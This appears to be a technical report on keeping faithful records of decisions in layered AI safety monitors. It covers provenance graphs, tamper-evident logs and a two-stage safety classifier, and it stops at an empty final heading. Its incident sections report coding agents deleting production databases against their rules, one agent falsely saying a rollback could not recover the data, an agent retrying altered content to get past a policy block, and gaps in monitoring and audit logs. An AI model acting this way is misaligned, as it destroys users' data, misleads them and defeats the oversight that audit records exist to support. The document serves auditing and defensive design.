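# Faithful records of decisions in layered AI safety systems

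## What a record of a safety decision has to show

A layered safety system runs several checks on the same AI output or action before it takes effect, either one after another or side by side. Each check is called a monitor, and it can be a fixed rule, a trained classifier, a language model acting as reviewer, or a person. A monitor returns a verdict, which is either a score or one of allow, block and escalate. Companies combine different kinds of monitors because each kind misses different things. A fixed rule takes almost no compute but ignores context, while a language-model reviewer can consider context but is slower and takes more compute.

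Stacking also makes the final decision harder to reconstruct. If a confidential file leaves a company, or a legitimate request fails for no visible reason, an auditor or regulator will want to know which monitors ran, what each of them received, and how their verdicts led to the outcome. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes auditability as a principle, meaning that authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. The AI model's own explanation of why it acted as it did is not independent evidence, because it is another output of the system under investigation.

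### One email and its checks

Suppose a company's purchasing agent, a language model with access to files and email, tries to email a supplier contract to an outside law firm. The harness is the code that runs the agent, calls its tools, and usually writes its log. It passes the request to an orchestrator, the code that calls the monitors and applies a combining rule to turn their verdicts into one outcome.

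The fixed rule compares the address with a list of barred domains. The law firm is not on the list, so the verdict is allow. A fast classifier, bought from a vendor, scores the message and its attachment for the risk of a leak. The score is 0.74, below the blocking threshold of 0.80, so the classifier does not block the message. Then a language-model reviewer, which the company rents from an AI developer, reads the covering note and the contract and returns block. It also returns a rationale, a piece of text explaining the verdict: the contract lists prices marked confidential, and nobody has approved their release. Under this company's combining rule, a single block is enough, so the outcome is block. The last component is a mail gateway, run by a hosting firm. A gateway is a component that an action must pass through to take effect. This one sends only what the orchestrator has approved,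 so the contract is not sent.

Four organisations are already involved in this one decision, and none of them can document all of it. The orchestrator can log what it sent to the classifier, but only the vendor can log which version of the classifier processed it, and only the hosting firm can log what was actually sent out. So it matters who the writer of each entry in a record was, meaning the component or organisation that produced it.

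### Decision provenance

In computing, the provenance of data is the record of where it came from, where it went and how it was processed along the way. Scientists keep such records so that others can repeat a computation. *Decision Provenance* (Singh, Cobbe and Norval, 2018) proposed applying the same methods to automated decisions. It defines decision provenance as a record of the inputs, processing steps and responsible parties that led to a decision, and of what followed from it. In its example, sensor readings feed a predictive model, the model's inferences go into a database, and a second model uses the database to trigger an action in the world. A different organisation may run each step.

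Most technical work on accountable algorithms at the time focused on the model itself, particularly its fairness or explainability. Singh and colleagues focused on the flow of data between components, partly because the law holds people and organisations to account. The transparency it requires usually concerns who was involved and what broadly happened to the data, more than how a model works internally. They also chose this focus because investigators tend to lose sight of data where it crosses from one firm's system to another's, and may then not know which component to examine. A record of the flows narrows the search, and investigators can then use model-specific methods. In the email example, a detailed understanding of the classifier's weights would not help an investigator who did not know that the classifier had never received the attachment.

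This division of labour leaves an awkward gap for layered systems that include a language model. At the reviewer, a pure data-flow record of the email would show only the message going in and the block coming out. But the reviewer also produces a rationale, which reads exactly like the missing account of how it decided, and whoever keeps the record may be tempted to file it as one.

The 2018 paper lists what someone would need to build but contains no working system. The first requirement is a way to capture the records. An application can disclose its own provenance, as a harness does when it logs its own agent, but the log then holds only what the programmer thought to include. Alternatively, the platform underneath can observe every flow, which misses less but produces far more data. A mail server that logs everything passing through it is closer to this second method. Records would also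 have to be linked across organisations that store them separately and may not want to share them. Trust is probably the hardest problem, since the parties who write the records often stand to lose by them. Singh and colleagues mentioned secure logging and attestation (a statement, signed by hardware or a cloud platform, of which program was running) as relevant to trust, but developed neither. They also left open how to represent the records in a common format and how to make them usable for readers who are not engineers.

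Tools now exist for parts of the list, but coverage is still patchy. *PROV-AGENT* (2025) describes an open-source system that records an agent's prompts, responses, tools and model calls, along with the rest of the workflow around them. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) presents a tamper-evident ledger for events from fine-tuning to deployment, with a proof of concept in Python. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 71 works on tracing what agents do, and the descriptions of the observability and provenance systems it compared reported no tamper-evidence, signing or attestation. *AI-Driven Scientific Computing Workflows* (2026), a review, still calls for a general layer that would link a model call and the model's state to its input, the decision rule, the resulting action and the consequences. It notes that *PROV-AGENT* is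 built around agents with prompts and responses, whereas a classifier may have neither. The fixed rule and the classifier in the email example may also have neither.

*Correct Is Not Governed* (2026) uses "decision provenance" more narrowly, to mean the authority and facts that materially governed an action, as opposed to those the agent merely retrieved. From here on, this report uses the term in its wider 2018 sense and introduces a separate term below for the question of what materially governed an outcome.

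### The email as a PROV graph

For a common format, Singh and colleagues pointed to PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) issued in 2013. Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, its core specification, build provenance from three types of thing:

- An entity is a physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects, such as a message or a verdict.
- An activity occurs over a period of time and acts on or with entities. Running a classifier is an activity.
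- An agent bears some responsibility for an activity, for an entity, or for what another agent does. It may be a person, an organisation or running software, so the word covers much more than AI agents.

Relations connect them. "Used" links an activity to an entity it began to make use of. "Was generated by" links an entity to the activity that finished producing it. "Was associated with" links an activity to an agent responsible for it, and can also name a plan, meaning the set of steps the agent meant to follow. In PROV's own notation, leaving out the lines that declare activities and agents, the email looks like this:

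```
entity(message)                          // note, address, contract
entity(ruleVerdict,   [ex:value="allow"])
entity(score,         [ex:value="0.74"])
entity(reviewVerdict, [ex:value="block"])
entity(rationale)
entity(outcome,       [ex:value="block"])
entity(anyBlockWins,  [prov:type='prov:Plan'])

used(checkRecipient, message)
wasGeneratedBy(ruleVerdict, checkRecipient)
used(classify, message)
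wasGeneratedBy(score, classify)
used(review, message)
wasGeneratedBy(reviewVerdict, review)
wasGeneratedBy(rationale, review)

used(combine, ruleVerdict)
used(combine, score)
used(combine, reviewVerdict)
wasGeneratedBy(outcome, combine)
used(gatewayCheck, outcome)

wasAssociatedWith(checkRecipient, orchestrator)
wasAssociatedWith(classify, classifierVendor)
wasAssociatedWith(review, aiDeveloper)
wasAssociatedWith(combine, orchestrator, anyBlockWins)
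wasAssociatedWith(gatewayCheck, hostingFirm)
```

A reader can start from the outcome and follow the links backwards to find every check that ran, its inputs and who is responsible for it. This is most of what Singh and colleagues wanted.

The three lines in which the combining step used a verdict or score have the same form and are all true, but only the reviewer's verdict made a difference. The outcome would have been the same if the fixed rule had returned block, or if the score had been 0.10. If the reviewer had returned allow, the contract would have gone out. An auditor can work this out by hand from the text of the combining rule and the three values. There is no such text for the reviewer's own decision, one step earlier. The graph contains the line `used(review, message)`, but the message includes a note, an address and a long contract, and any phrase in it might have determined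 the reviewer's verdict.

Moreau and Missier illustrate the problem with a painter who mixes some paint but never puts it on the canvas. The activity used the paint and generated the painting, but nobody would normally say that the painting derives from that paint. PROV has a separate relation for derivation, and the specification deliberately leaves open how to establish it. Wang and colleagues make the same distinction for AI agents. In their scheme, "use" records that a step consumed something, while "depend-on" means the step would have gone differently without it. A step may consume ten items and depend on only one.

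*Causality and the Semantics of Provenance* (Cheney, 2010) makes this point formally for the Open Provenance Model, a forerunner of PROV. It treats a provenance graph as a causal model in which a function computes each node's value from the nodes feeding into it, and compares the graph's links with "actual causes" as Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl define them. Roughly, a fact is an actual cause of an outcome if both occurred and changing the fact, possibly with some other variables set to chosen values, would have changed the outcome. Every actual cause appears as a link in the graph, but not every link is an actual cause, so following all the links backwards finds the causes and perhaps a great deal else. A cleverer search of the links can't fix this in general, because deciding what counts as an actual cause is NP-hard (no known method is fast on every case) even when all the variables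 are simply true or false, whereas the graph queries Cheney considered always run quickly.

An investigator can still use the over-approximation to rule out components. If the graph is complete, a component with no path to the outcome did not contribute to it.

### Four properties, four ways to fail

That "if" carries a lot of weight, because PROV is a format and puts no limit on what people write in it. The documentation of prov, a Python library for producing such records, describes provenance as someone's account of what happened; two people can give conflicting accounts and both are valid PROV. Whether an account is good evidence depends on four separate properties:

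- Integrity: nobody has changed the entries since the writer made them.
- Completeness: the record contains every event of the relevant kind.
- Truth at the time of writing: each entry was correct when the writer made it.
- Causal faithfulness: the record names what in fact produced the outcome, and not a plausible story about it.

In *Towards an accountable Internet of Things*, a follow-up by the 2018 team, Norval, Cobbe and Singh (2021) asked for records that are relevant, accurate, proportionate and comprehensible, and explained "accurate" as correct, complete and representative. An auditor does better to treat these properties separately, because a safeguard for one can do nothing for another. The email record can fail any one of the four while meeting the other three.

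A record first needs integrity, which means that its entries remain as they were written. If an administrator, embarrassed at how close 0.74 came to the threshold, changes the score in the log to 0.14 a week after the event, the record loses its integrity. This is so even though no event is missing, the entry was true when the orchestrator wrote it, and the record still correctly names the reviewer's block as the cause.

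Cryptographic hashes and digital signatures can show whether someone has altered a log entry. A hash is a short, fixed-length string that a public formula computes from a file or log entry. Changing one character of the input produces a very different string, and there is no practical way to find two inputs with the same hash, so anyone who kept the old hash can tell that the entry has changed. A signer uses a private key to compute a digital signature from the entry, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed exactly this text. Both tools depend on who controls the hashes and the private key, because an administrator who can edit the log, replace the stored hashes and sign with the log's own key can change entries without leaving a trace.

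*Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) grades the protection of a log on four levels, from none, through append-only and hash-chained (each entry carries a hash that binds it to the one before), to signed. In the paper's tests, checking each action before it ran and writing a tamper-evident record of it added a median of only 8.3 milliseconds.

Tamper-evident logging does not ensure that a record is complete. Suppose that after the block the agent asks again, with a new covering note claiming that the supplier has agreed to release the prices. This time the reviewer returns allow and the gateway sends the contract. The orchestrator's log has no entries for the second request, perhaps because of a crash or because someone had switched logging off. Every entry about the first request is unaltered, true, and right about what caused the block. An auditor who reads them will conclude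 that the contract never left. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) shows that leaving out an action changes neither the signed entries nor an outside party's checkpoint of them, so both still verify. Sardianos, Pla and colleagues (2026), in *HANSARD*, a proposed architecture for investigating AI agents, state that tamper-evident logging proves integrity and never completeness. In this case the mail gateway's log would reveal the omission, because a different organisation writes it.

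Nian and colleagues describe nearly the opposite case, a log that shows an agent querying customer records and then sending an email. It omits that a policy check had blocked an earlier version, that the agent had retried with altered content, and that a person had approved the second attempt. Without those steps, nobody can tell a clean run from a retry that bypassed the policy. A missing field can be as serious as a missing event. Nian and colleagues prove that if a policy depends on a field that none of the relevant entries contains, compliance is undecidable however many events the log holds. If the log omitted the email recipient's address, for example, nobody could use it to tell whether the fixed rule worked.

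An ordinary bug can make a log entry false when it is written. Suppose the orchestrator passes the classifier only the covering note but logs that it passed both the note and the contract. The entry is false from the start, even though nobody edits it later, the log has an entry for every call, and the reviewer's block is what stopped the email. A signature on the entry establishes who made the false statement, which helps assign responsibility, but it gives no reason to believe the statement. To catch the error, an auditor would need the vendor's own record of what the classifier received.

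Causal faithfulness is the strangest of the four because a record can lack it even when every entry is true. In the confidential prices example, the log quotes the reviewer's rationale verbatim. But suppose the reviewer still blocks the message when the prices are removed, and allows it when the prices are restored and the word "urgent" is deleted from the covering note. Each version would need several runs, since a language model's output can vary. If the results held, the prices would be a plausible explanation, but a record that gave them as the reason for the block would be wrong about the cause.

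Sardianos and colleagues handle this by including an agent's account of its own reasoning in the graph as an object with no causal links. The rationale in the PROV graph above has the same status, since the review generated it and no link leads from it to the outcome. Wang and colleagues would allow a link based on a stated rationale, but only with the label "declared", the weakest grade in their scheme. They also observe that finer logging cannot show whether the outcome depended on a particular input. That requires finding out what would have happened otherwise, through replay, deliberate removal of inputs, or tracking of how information moved through the system. For an auditable agent, they advise keeping the log at the level of individual steps and putting the remaining resources into the ability to rerun those steps, along with a protocol for people to judge whether the evidence supported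 the decision. Rerunning the email review requires storing the exact message, the reviewer's instructions and settings, and the model version. Nobody can repeat the test once the AI developer retires that version.

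## Three incidents in which the log or the agent's own account fell short

In two of these three incidents, a coding agent deleted a live database and then explained its actions. The third was a fault in a commercial audit log. None of the systems had a stack of monitors like the one in the email example. Each case involves one kind of action and a few records, so it is easier to see who wrote each record and whether anyone could check it. The public accounts of the two deletions include no raw server logs, so parts of both rest on one party's word.

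### Replit, July 2025

Replit runs a platform on which people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses, was using it to build an app around a database of business contacts. Fortune (2025) reported from Lemkin's posts on X that, after nine days, the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, when nobody should change anything.

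The deletion is well established. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed it on 20 July in a post that NDTV reproduced, even though he had an obvious interest in denying it. The size of the loss is less certain, because the exact figures come from the affected company, SaaStr, which reported losing 1,206 executive records and at least 1,196 company profiles. The agent wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", but Lemkin had been working with it for nine days. The contacts may have taken longer to collect.

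The agent falsely told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function, which returns an app to an earlier saved state, could not help because every version of the database was gone. In a post that LatestLY embedded, Lemkin then reported that the rollback had worked. The Stack pointed out that Replit's quick-start guide already told users that a rollback reverses database changes. Accounts differ on who restored the data. Fortune credits Lemkin, while a Fast Company article, quoted in the University of Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, credits Replit.

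SaaStr wrote that the agent "lied" and tried to conceal what it had done. It also wrote that the agent had no access to Replit's internal documentation on backups, and a model without that documentation could make the same false claim without trying to conceal anything. Fortune reported that Lemkin considered both explanations. Whatever the reason, the false claim nearly prevented the recovery, according to SaaStr.

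The agent's explanation of why it deleted the data is harder to assess. It wrote that it had panicked when database queries came back empty. To test that, an investigator would need the commands in order, the query results, and the instructions in force at the time. As The Stack noted, Lemkin did not publish the exact prompts or the full sequence of events. Masad promised a post-mortem to determine what had happened, so Replit evidently did not regard the agent's answer as conclusive. Yet SaaStr's later write-up gives the panic as the cause. Only the quotation marks around the verb signal any doubt, and there is no sign that anyone had checked the agent's explanation.

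The code freeze left no record of its own either. SaaStr counted eleven warnings in capital letters, but these were messages to the agent, and SaaStr maintains that Replit's platform could not enforce a freeze. If a rule exists only in a prompt, no separate component applies it, so there is no verdict to log when the agent breaks it. An auditor could find the warnings in the conversation and the deletion in the database, but would have to connect them by hand.

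Replit's later documentation describes checkpoints that save the database's contents along with the project files and the conversation. Comparing two checkpoints would show what had disappeared between them, whatever the agent wrote about it. But for live databases, Replit now keeps restorable history for 7 days on one plan and 28 days on two others, so an investigator who arrives later may have only the conversation.

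### PocketOS, April 2026

A deletion in April 2026 left more evidence, because a second company had handled the request and published its own account. PocketOS makes booking software for car-rental firms. Cursor, a coding agent running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's production database, the live one that its customers depend on. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* dates the deletion to 24 April. Railway, a cloud provider, hosted the database.

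PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, gave this account the next day in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a statement posted on X. The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a test environment, when it ran into mismatched credentials. It set out to fix this by deleting a storage volume. It searched for an API token, a string of characters that authorises requests to a service, and found one in an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web domains and had not realised that it could also delete volumes. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete one volume, and Railway's interface carried it out without requiring confirmation. By Crane's count, the deletion took nine seconds.

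Afterwards Crane asked the agent why it had made the deletion. The agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, had not checked, and had violated every principle it was given. Crane reprinted the reply word for word in the statement, called it a confession, and described it as the agent "on the record, in writing". Crane also cited it against Cursor as proof that the agent had known its safety rules and ignored them. Live Science took its headline from the same text.

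Parts of the reply can be checked. Crane confirms that the rules quoted in it are consistent with Cursor's published instructions to its model and with PocketOS's own. But the quoted rule about destructive actions concerns commands in git, a tool for tracking versions of code, and deleting a storage volume is not a git command. The agent extends the rule to the deletion by arguing that deleting a volume is far worse. That is reasonable enough, but the agent made the argument afterward, so it is not evidence that the agent had applied or even considered the rule before deleting the volume.

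The sentence about guessing is even weaker evidence, because it describes what the model believed before the deletion but was written after the outcome was known. An investigator could check Cursor's session log for support, such as whether the agent had opened any file linking that volume to staging. Crane's statement reproduces only the command and the reply from the session.

Mahmoud Abdelwahab's post on Railway's blog, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the request carried a valid token, that the token had access to the whole account, that the target was a production volume, and that the deletion ran immediately. Railway could know all of this from its own systems, but it did not publish the log entries, and the command in the post is the one from Crane's statement, including the shortened volume number. Readers therefore have to rely on Railway's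 word for what its infrastructure recorded. Railway's account is still some evidence, because it agrees with Crane's on the request and its immediate effect, even though Crane was publicly blaming Railway and had contacted lawyers.

Even the raw entries would have left gaps. Abdelwahab explains that Railway's interface handled the request exactly as it would have handled one from an automated script. The printed command contains a token and an instruction to delete, but nothing to show that an AI agent sent it. Evidence that one did has to come from PocketOS and from whatever Cursor stored. Abdelwahab also writes that the agent considered deletion a reasonable step towards fixing something unrelated. Railway's servers could not have observed that, so Abdelwahab is presumably repeating Crane's account, or the agent's.

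Crane was wrong about the backups. The statement said that they had gone with the volume and that the newest usable copy was three months old. This was a fair reading of Railway's documentation, which warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion had extended to the backups through the old route into Railway's system, but it only made them look unavailable on the dashboard, and Railway also keeps separate off-site copies in case of disaster. The data was back by 30 April, as Crane and Railway both confirmed publicly, and Leib (2026) reported it on their word in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. So a person working from official documentation made much the same mistake about recovery as the Replit agent had. The dashboard, which is also a derived account, would have seemed to confirm the mistake, and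 it took recovering the data to settle the question.

The two companies also disagree about whether Railway let users limit what a token could do. Crane wrote that it did not. Abdelwahab lists narrower tokens, restricted to one workspace or one project, but concedes that Railway's process for creating a token did not make it obvious which kind to pick. Checking which kinds Railway offered that week would settle this without a log. Both companies agree that this particular token could delete the volume.

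Authentication was the only check outside the model, and it allowed the request. The other safeguards Crane had counted on were all text in the model's instructions. Crane concluded that such text is advisory and that enforcement has to happen in the interface and the token system. Railway has since begun delaying these requests by 48 hours, as its dashboard already did with deletions.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot, 2025

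The third incident involved an audit log rather than a model's explanation of its own actions. Microsoft keeps this log for administrators to record the use of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers questions using a company's own files and messages. According to Microsoft's documentation, each entry has a field that refers to all the files, emails and other resources Copilot accessed to meet a request. Companies check these entries when they suspect that an employee has been collecting documents before leaving, or when the law requires them to track who has seen personal data.

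On 4 July 2025 Zack Korman, chief technology officer of the security-training company Pistachio, noticed that Copilot's audit log was unreliable. Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You* describes how Copilot could read a file and use its contents in an answer without the log recording the access. Whether the file appeared in the log depended on how Copilot presented its answer, which a user could influence. Korman found the problem by accident, when Pistachio was building a product that used the log and the entries came out inconsistent.

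Korman calls the log empty, and heise online's *AI assistant* describes an empty log entry. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) reports more precisely that using Copilot still produced an audit event, but that the event lacked the file's name. An investigator could have seen that an employee had used Copilot at a certain time, but not which document was involved. Nian and colleagues analysed this missing-field problem. If policy allows only the payroll team to read the salary file, such a log cannot show whether anyone broke that policy.

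The log also had no second entry to compare. When a person opens a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, the log records an ordinary file-access event. When Copilot reads the file on that person's behalf, Korman explains, the log records only a Copilot interaction. Microsoft intended this, and Korman agrees with it, because the user never opened the file directly. But it means the record of the file being read depends entirely on the Copilot entry being right.

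Korman reports no explanation from Microsoft of the cause. One possible cause, inferred from the behaviour, is that the logging code built its list of files from the references attached to the finished answer instead of from the step that fetched the files. Other designs could produce the same result.

The main source for Microsoft's response is Korman, whose account heise online largely repeats. Microsoft's security team began reproducing the fault on 7 July, and by 10 July Copilot's behaviour had already changed. On 2 August the team announced that a full fix would arrive on 17 August. It rated the fault "important", one level below "critical", and declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier that lets customers track a known vulnerability. At first it explained that the fix would arrive automatically and customers had nothing to do. Korman says Microsoft added on a 14 August call that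 it had no plans to disclose the problem.

Microsoft and Korman disagree about the log entries made before the repair. Microsoft's reason makes sense for most software faults, since a customer with the repaired version is safe. But a log's earlier entries are still in use after the repair. A hospital that relies on its July entries to establish who read a patient's file needs to know about the gap even though it has nothing to install. Korman also argues that any organisation with Copilot licences probably has a faulty log. Korman extrapolates this from having met the problem by chance, and could no longer produce a screenshot of that case. Microsoft would be better placed to estimate how often the problem happened, but Korman reports no such figure from the company.

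The fault may also have lasted much longer than that summer. According to heise online, Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had told the Black Hat security conference in August 2024 about errors in the logging of Copilot's file access. Korman, who learned of the talk afterwards, believes Bargury described the same flaw.

After Microsoft fixed the problem, Office 365 for IT Pros, which is independent of both Korman and Microsoft, repeated the test and found the files listed in the audit record. This was a single test in August 2025, and logging can break again. The security company Datadog reported that Copilot Studio, a separate Microsoft product for building agents, was failing to log some administrative changes. Microsoft fixed logging for all four kinds of event affected, but Knowles (2026), in *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio*, found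 two of them missing or intermittent again in later tests.

### What makes an entry appear

The records in these cases have different causes. Railway's interface handled a deletion because a request arrived, and an entry made at that point would exist whether or not the agent later described the deletion honestly. The agent's reply to Crane exists because Crane asked a question, and it could have been different even if the same thing had happened to the database.

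Copilot's log is the awkward case because its contents varied with the answer, even though it resembled a record made where data is accessed. It had structured fields, software wrote it automatically, and according to the documentation it would include references to everything Copilot had read. A buyer can test for this problem without seeing the code by having the assistant read the same file several times, varying only the way it answers, and comparing the log entries. If the entries change, at least part of the log derives from the model's output. Korman in effect ran this test. Keeping the answer the same and changing the file is also a useful test.

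A log entry made at the point of access or effect can record the operation, the target, the time and the credential, but not the reason for the action. It usually cannot identify the agent behind a shared credential, which is a good reason to give every agent its own token. If Replit's database had logged every query and its result, the log could have confirmed the agent's claim that some queries came back empty shortly before the deletion. It could not have established that the empty results led to the deletion. A later section covers experiments on stated reasons, which address that question directly.

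An agent's statements about itself can still give an investigator a lead. The reply to Crane raises the possibility that staging and production shared a volume number, and PocketOS could check its configuration files for evidence of that.

The same distinction affects how a programmer should write the orchestrator in the email example. The orchestrator could log the attachment using the file name from the agent's covering note, which mentions a supplier contract, or it could compute and log a hash of the file it actually passes to the classifier. The two entries would usually refer to the same file, but if the agent attached the wrong one, only the hash would let an auditor find out which file the classifier had checked.

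## A two-stage safety classifier: which checks ran and which caused the outcome

In both database deletions, the agents faced almost no checks outside the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes an Anthropic system with two such checks, in enough detail to work out what a record of its decisions would need. The system screens exchanges with Claude (a user's request together with the model's answer) for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. One check runs on every exchange, and the other runs on about one in eighteen. When both run, a formula combines their scores.

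### From two scores to one decision

The first check is a linear probe. At every token (a word or part of a word), a language model computes a large set of intermediate numbers called activations. The probe takes only these activations as input, not the text. It multiplies each one by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for how likely the exchange is to be harmful. Claude has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier with 4 billion parameters.

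The probe's score changes as Claude writes its answer, and the system smooths it with a moving average so that one odd token has little effect. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the second check, a classifier that Anthropic built by further training a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5. Unlike the probe, this classifier reads the text, with the request and the answer together.

Both scores are logits, numbers that can be positive or negative. Zero stands for even odds, and a higher number means the exchange is more likely to be harmful. When both checks have run, the system computes

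*z*(final) = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(classifier)

and refuses if the result is too high. The paper's description of the production system gives these weights but no numbers for the thresholds. Suppose, then, that the system escalates above 0 and refuses above 1. An exchange with a probe score of 2.4 and a classifier score of −0.4 gets 1.32 − 0.18 = 1.14, so the system refuses. Yet the classifier's own score was on the harmless side of zero. A log that kept only the second score would make this refusal look like a malfunction.

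Anthropic measured the system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the refusal rate was 0.05%. Of every 10,000 exchanges, then, roughly 550 reached the classifier and 5 ended in a refusal verdict. Cunningham and colleagues compare this design with three others:

| System | Compute overhead (previous generation = 100) | Refusal rate on production traffic |
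|---|---|---|
| Previous generation: one classifier for requests, one for answers | 100.0 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier reading request and answer together | 150.0 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Adding the probe cut the two-stage design's compute by a factor of about eight but slightly increased refusals. The paper's headline comparison is with the 0.38% refusal rate Anthropic had reported for an earlier system. The paper's table gives a rate of 0.073% for the previous generation, so the improvement since then is real but much smaller. Anthropic's *next generation constitutional classifiers*, a summary for general readers, puts the added compute at about 1%, which is plausible because the earlier system added 23%, and 3.5% of 23% is 0.8%. Testers paid to break the new system found one serious weakness in about 198,000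 attempts, the lowest rate of the four designs.

These production figures come from a shadow deployment, in which a system runs on live traffic but its verdicts don't take effect. The paper describes the system as guarding Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its figures end on 1 January 2026 and don't establish which weights and thresholds Anthropic has used to refuse requests since then. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a similar stack in use on the company's internal traffic. It starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer and two further layers of automated investigation, and ends with a human response.

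### What each monitor's entry should contain

In the shadow deployment, the classifier did not run on about 94.5% of traffic. A log with one column per monitor still needs a value in the classifier's column for those exchanges, and a careless programmer will let it default to 0 or "pass". An auditor who counted those entries would conclude that the classifier had cleared nearly every exchange, when it had checked only about one in eighteen.

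To avoid this, the record should have an entry for every monitor in the system, whether or not it ran, containing:

- a start marker, written before the monitor runs, and an end marker, written when it returns
- a hash of the exact input the monitor received
- the versions of the model, of its prompt and of the policy it applied
- the raw score and the threshold in force at the time
- the verdict
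- if the monitor did not run, the reason.

The software has to write the start and end markers separately. If it writes a single entry at the end, a monitor that crashes halfway leaves no record. With separate markers, an auditor who finds a start without an end can see that something went wrong and roughly when. The raw score and threshold are worth keeping alongside the verdict because a company may change the threshold many times a year, and no one can tell from "allow" alone whether the same message would pass today.

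Hashing the input is simple for the classifier, which receives text, and harder for the probe, which reads the model's activations. The paper's example of a 27-billion-parameter model has 46 layers with 4,096 activations each, or 188,416 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, a 1,000-token answer produces about 377 megabytes of activations, and hardly any company would store that for every exchange. A practical record would instead hash the token sequence and name the exact build of the guarded model, so that somebody could recompute the activations. The build matters because an update to Claude changes the probe's input even if nobody has changed the probe.

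Hashing alone may not keep short inputs confidential. Anyone who suspects that a hash represents a particular email address can hash that address and compare the two. If the record must keep addresses confidential, the system should mix a secret random value into each input before hashing it. When this system stops an answer partway through, the entry should also give the token at which it stopped, because the user may already have read everything before that point.

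For the decision as a whole, the record should also include the version of the combining rule, because an auditor who applies the wrong weights to the correct scores can get the wrong outcome. In Cunningham and colleagues' offline tests, weights of about 0.5 each worked nearly as well as any, but the production system uses 0.55 and 0.45. The record also needs confirmation that the outcome took effect, preferably from the component that enforces it. During the shadow month, a log of outcomes alone would have listed refusals that no user received.

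Even perfect entries cover only the traffic connected to a monitor. According to *Agents could have slipped past the OpenAI monitoring system* (Constantin, 2026), the evaluation group METR reported in October 2026 that OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents had not covered reinforcement learning runs, and OpenAI now monitors every such run of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra. To find such a gap, an auditor needs a separate count of outputs or actions to compare with the number of recorded decisions.

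### Combining rules in access control

Software that controls access to files has long had to merge conflicting verdicts, and its designers have already named most of the ways this can go wrong. XACML (eXtensible Access Control Markup Language) is a standard for such decisions from the industry body OASIS. Version 3.0 dates from 2013, and a draft of version 4.0 exists. An XACML policy evaluates to Permit, Deny, NotApplicable (the policy does not cover the request), or Indeterminate (the evaluation failed, perhaps because necessary information was missing). A combining algorithm turns the results of several policies or rules into one.

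OASIS's *XACML 3.0 Additional Combining Algorithms Profile Version 1.0* also divides failed checks into three kinds. Indeterminate{D} marks a check that could have returned Deny but never Permit, Indeterminate{P} marks the reverse, and Indeterminate{DP} marks a check that could have returned either. A failed leak classifier would usually be Indeterminate{D}, because it can only block.

The choice of algorithm can reverse the outcome. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithms*, documentation from a company that sells access-control software, illustrates this with three rules that return Permit, Deny and NotApplicable in that order. The middle column below shows that case, and the right-hand column shows one in which two checks permit the action and a third fails before it can deny it.

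| Combining algorithm | Permit, Deny, NotApplicable | Permit, Permit, Indeterminate{D} |
|---|---|---|
| Deny-overrides: one Deny is enough | Deny | Indeterminate{DP} |
| Permit-overrides: one Permit is enough | Permit | Permit |
| First-applicable: the first rule that applies decides | Permit | Permit |
| Deny-unless-permit | Permit | Permit |
| Permit-unless-deny | Deny | Permit |

In the right-hand column, only the deny-overrides outcome shows any sign that a check failed. Axiomatics' *Combining algorithm* explains that the last two algorithms exist for cases where it is desirable to hide NotApplicable and Indeterminate, so that the answer is always Permit or Deny. This is convenient for the software that acts on the answer, but a company's monitor can be down for weeks while every outcome is still a Permit or Deny. A record therefore needs the separate verdicts as well as the combined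 one.

The email example has a small mistake that NotApplicable would fix. The law firm was not on the list of barred domains, and the log recorded the fixed rule's verdict as "allow". In XACML, the verdict would be NotApplicable, because the rule can only bar addresses and doesn't bar this one. Both verdicts lead to the same outcome under the company's own combining rule. Under permit-overrides, however, an "allow" from the fixed rule would override the reviewer's block, and the contract would be sent.

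The onPermitApplySecond algorithm comes closest to Anthropic's cascade. If the first policy returns Permit, the second policy decides. If the first returns Deny, NotApplicable or Indeterminate, a third policy decides, or the result is NotApplicable if there is no third. A programmer could use the algorithm to build an escalation step, with Permit from the first policy meaning "send this on to the classifier". But if the first stage crashed, the algorithm would skip the classifier, just as it would if the first stage had found nothing suspicious. The algorithm also works on verdicts, so it cannot express a weighted sum of scores.

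None of XACML's four values means that a check never ran, but under first-applicable, the rules after the deciding one may have no result. A record of a layered safety system should therefore have a separate "not run" status.

The record should also identify the combining rule by a hash of the code that ran, since a description in words may not be precise enough. Ramli, Nielson and Nielson observe that the XACML standard defines its normal behaviour in English paragraphs, which leads to misinterpretation and ambiguity, so they wrote a formal version. A rule like "block if the monitors agree" in a company's manual has the same problem.

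### Decision logs in Open Policy Agent

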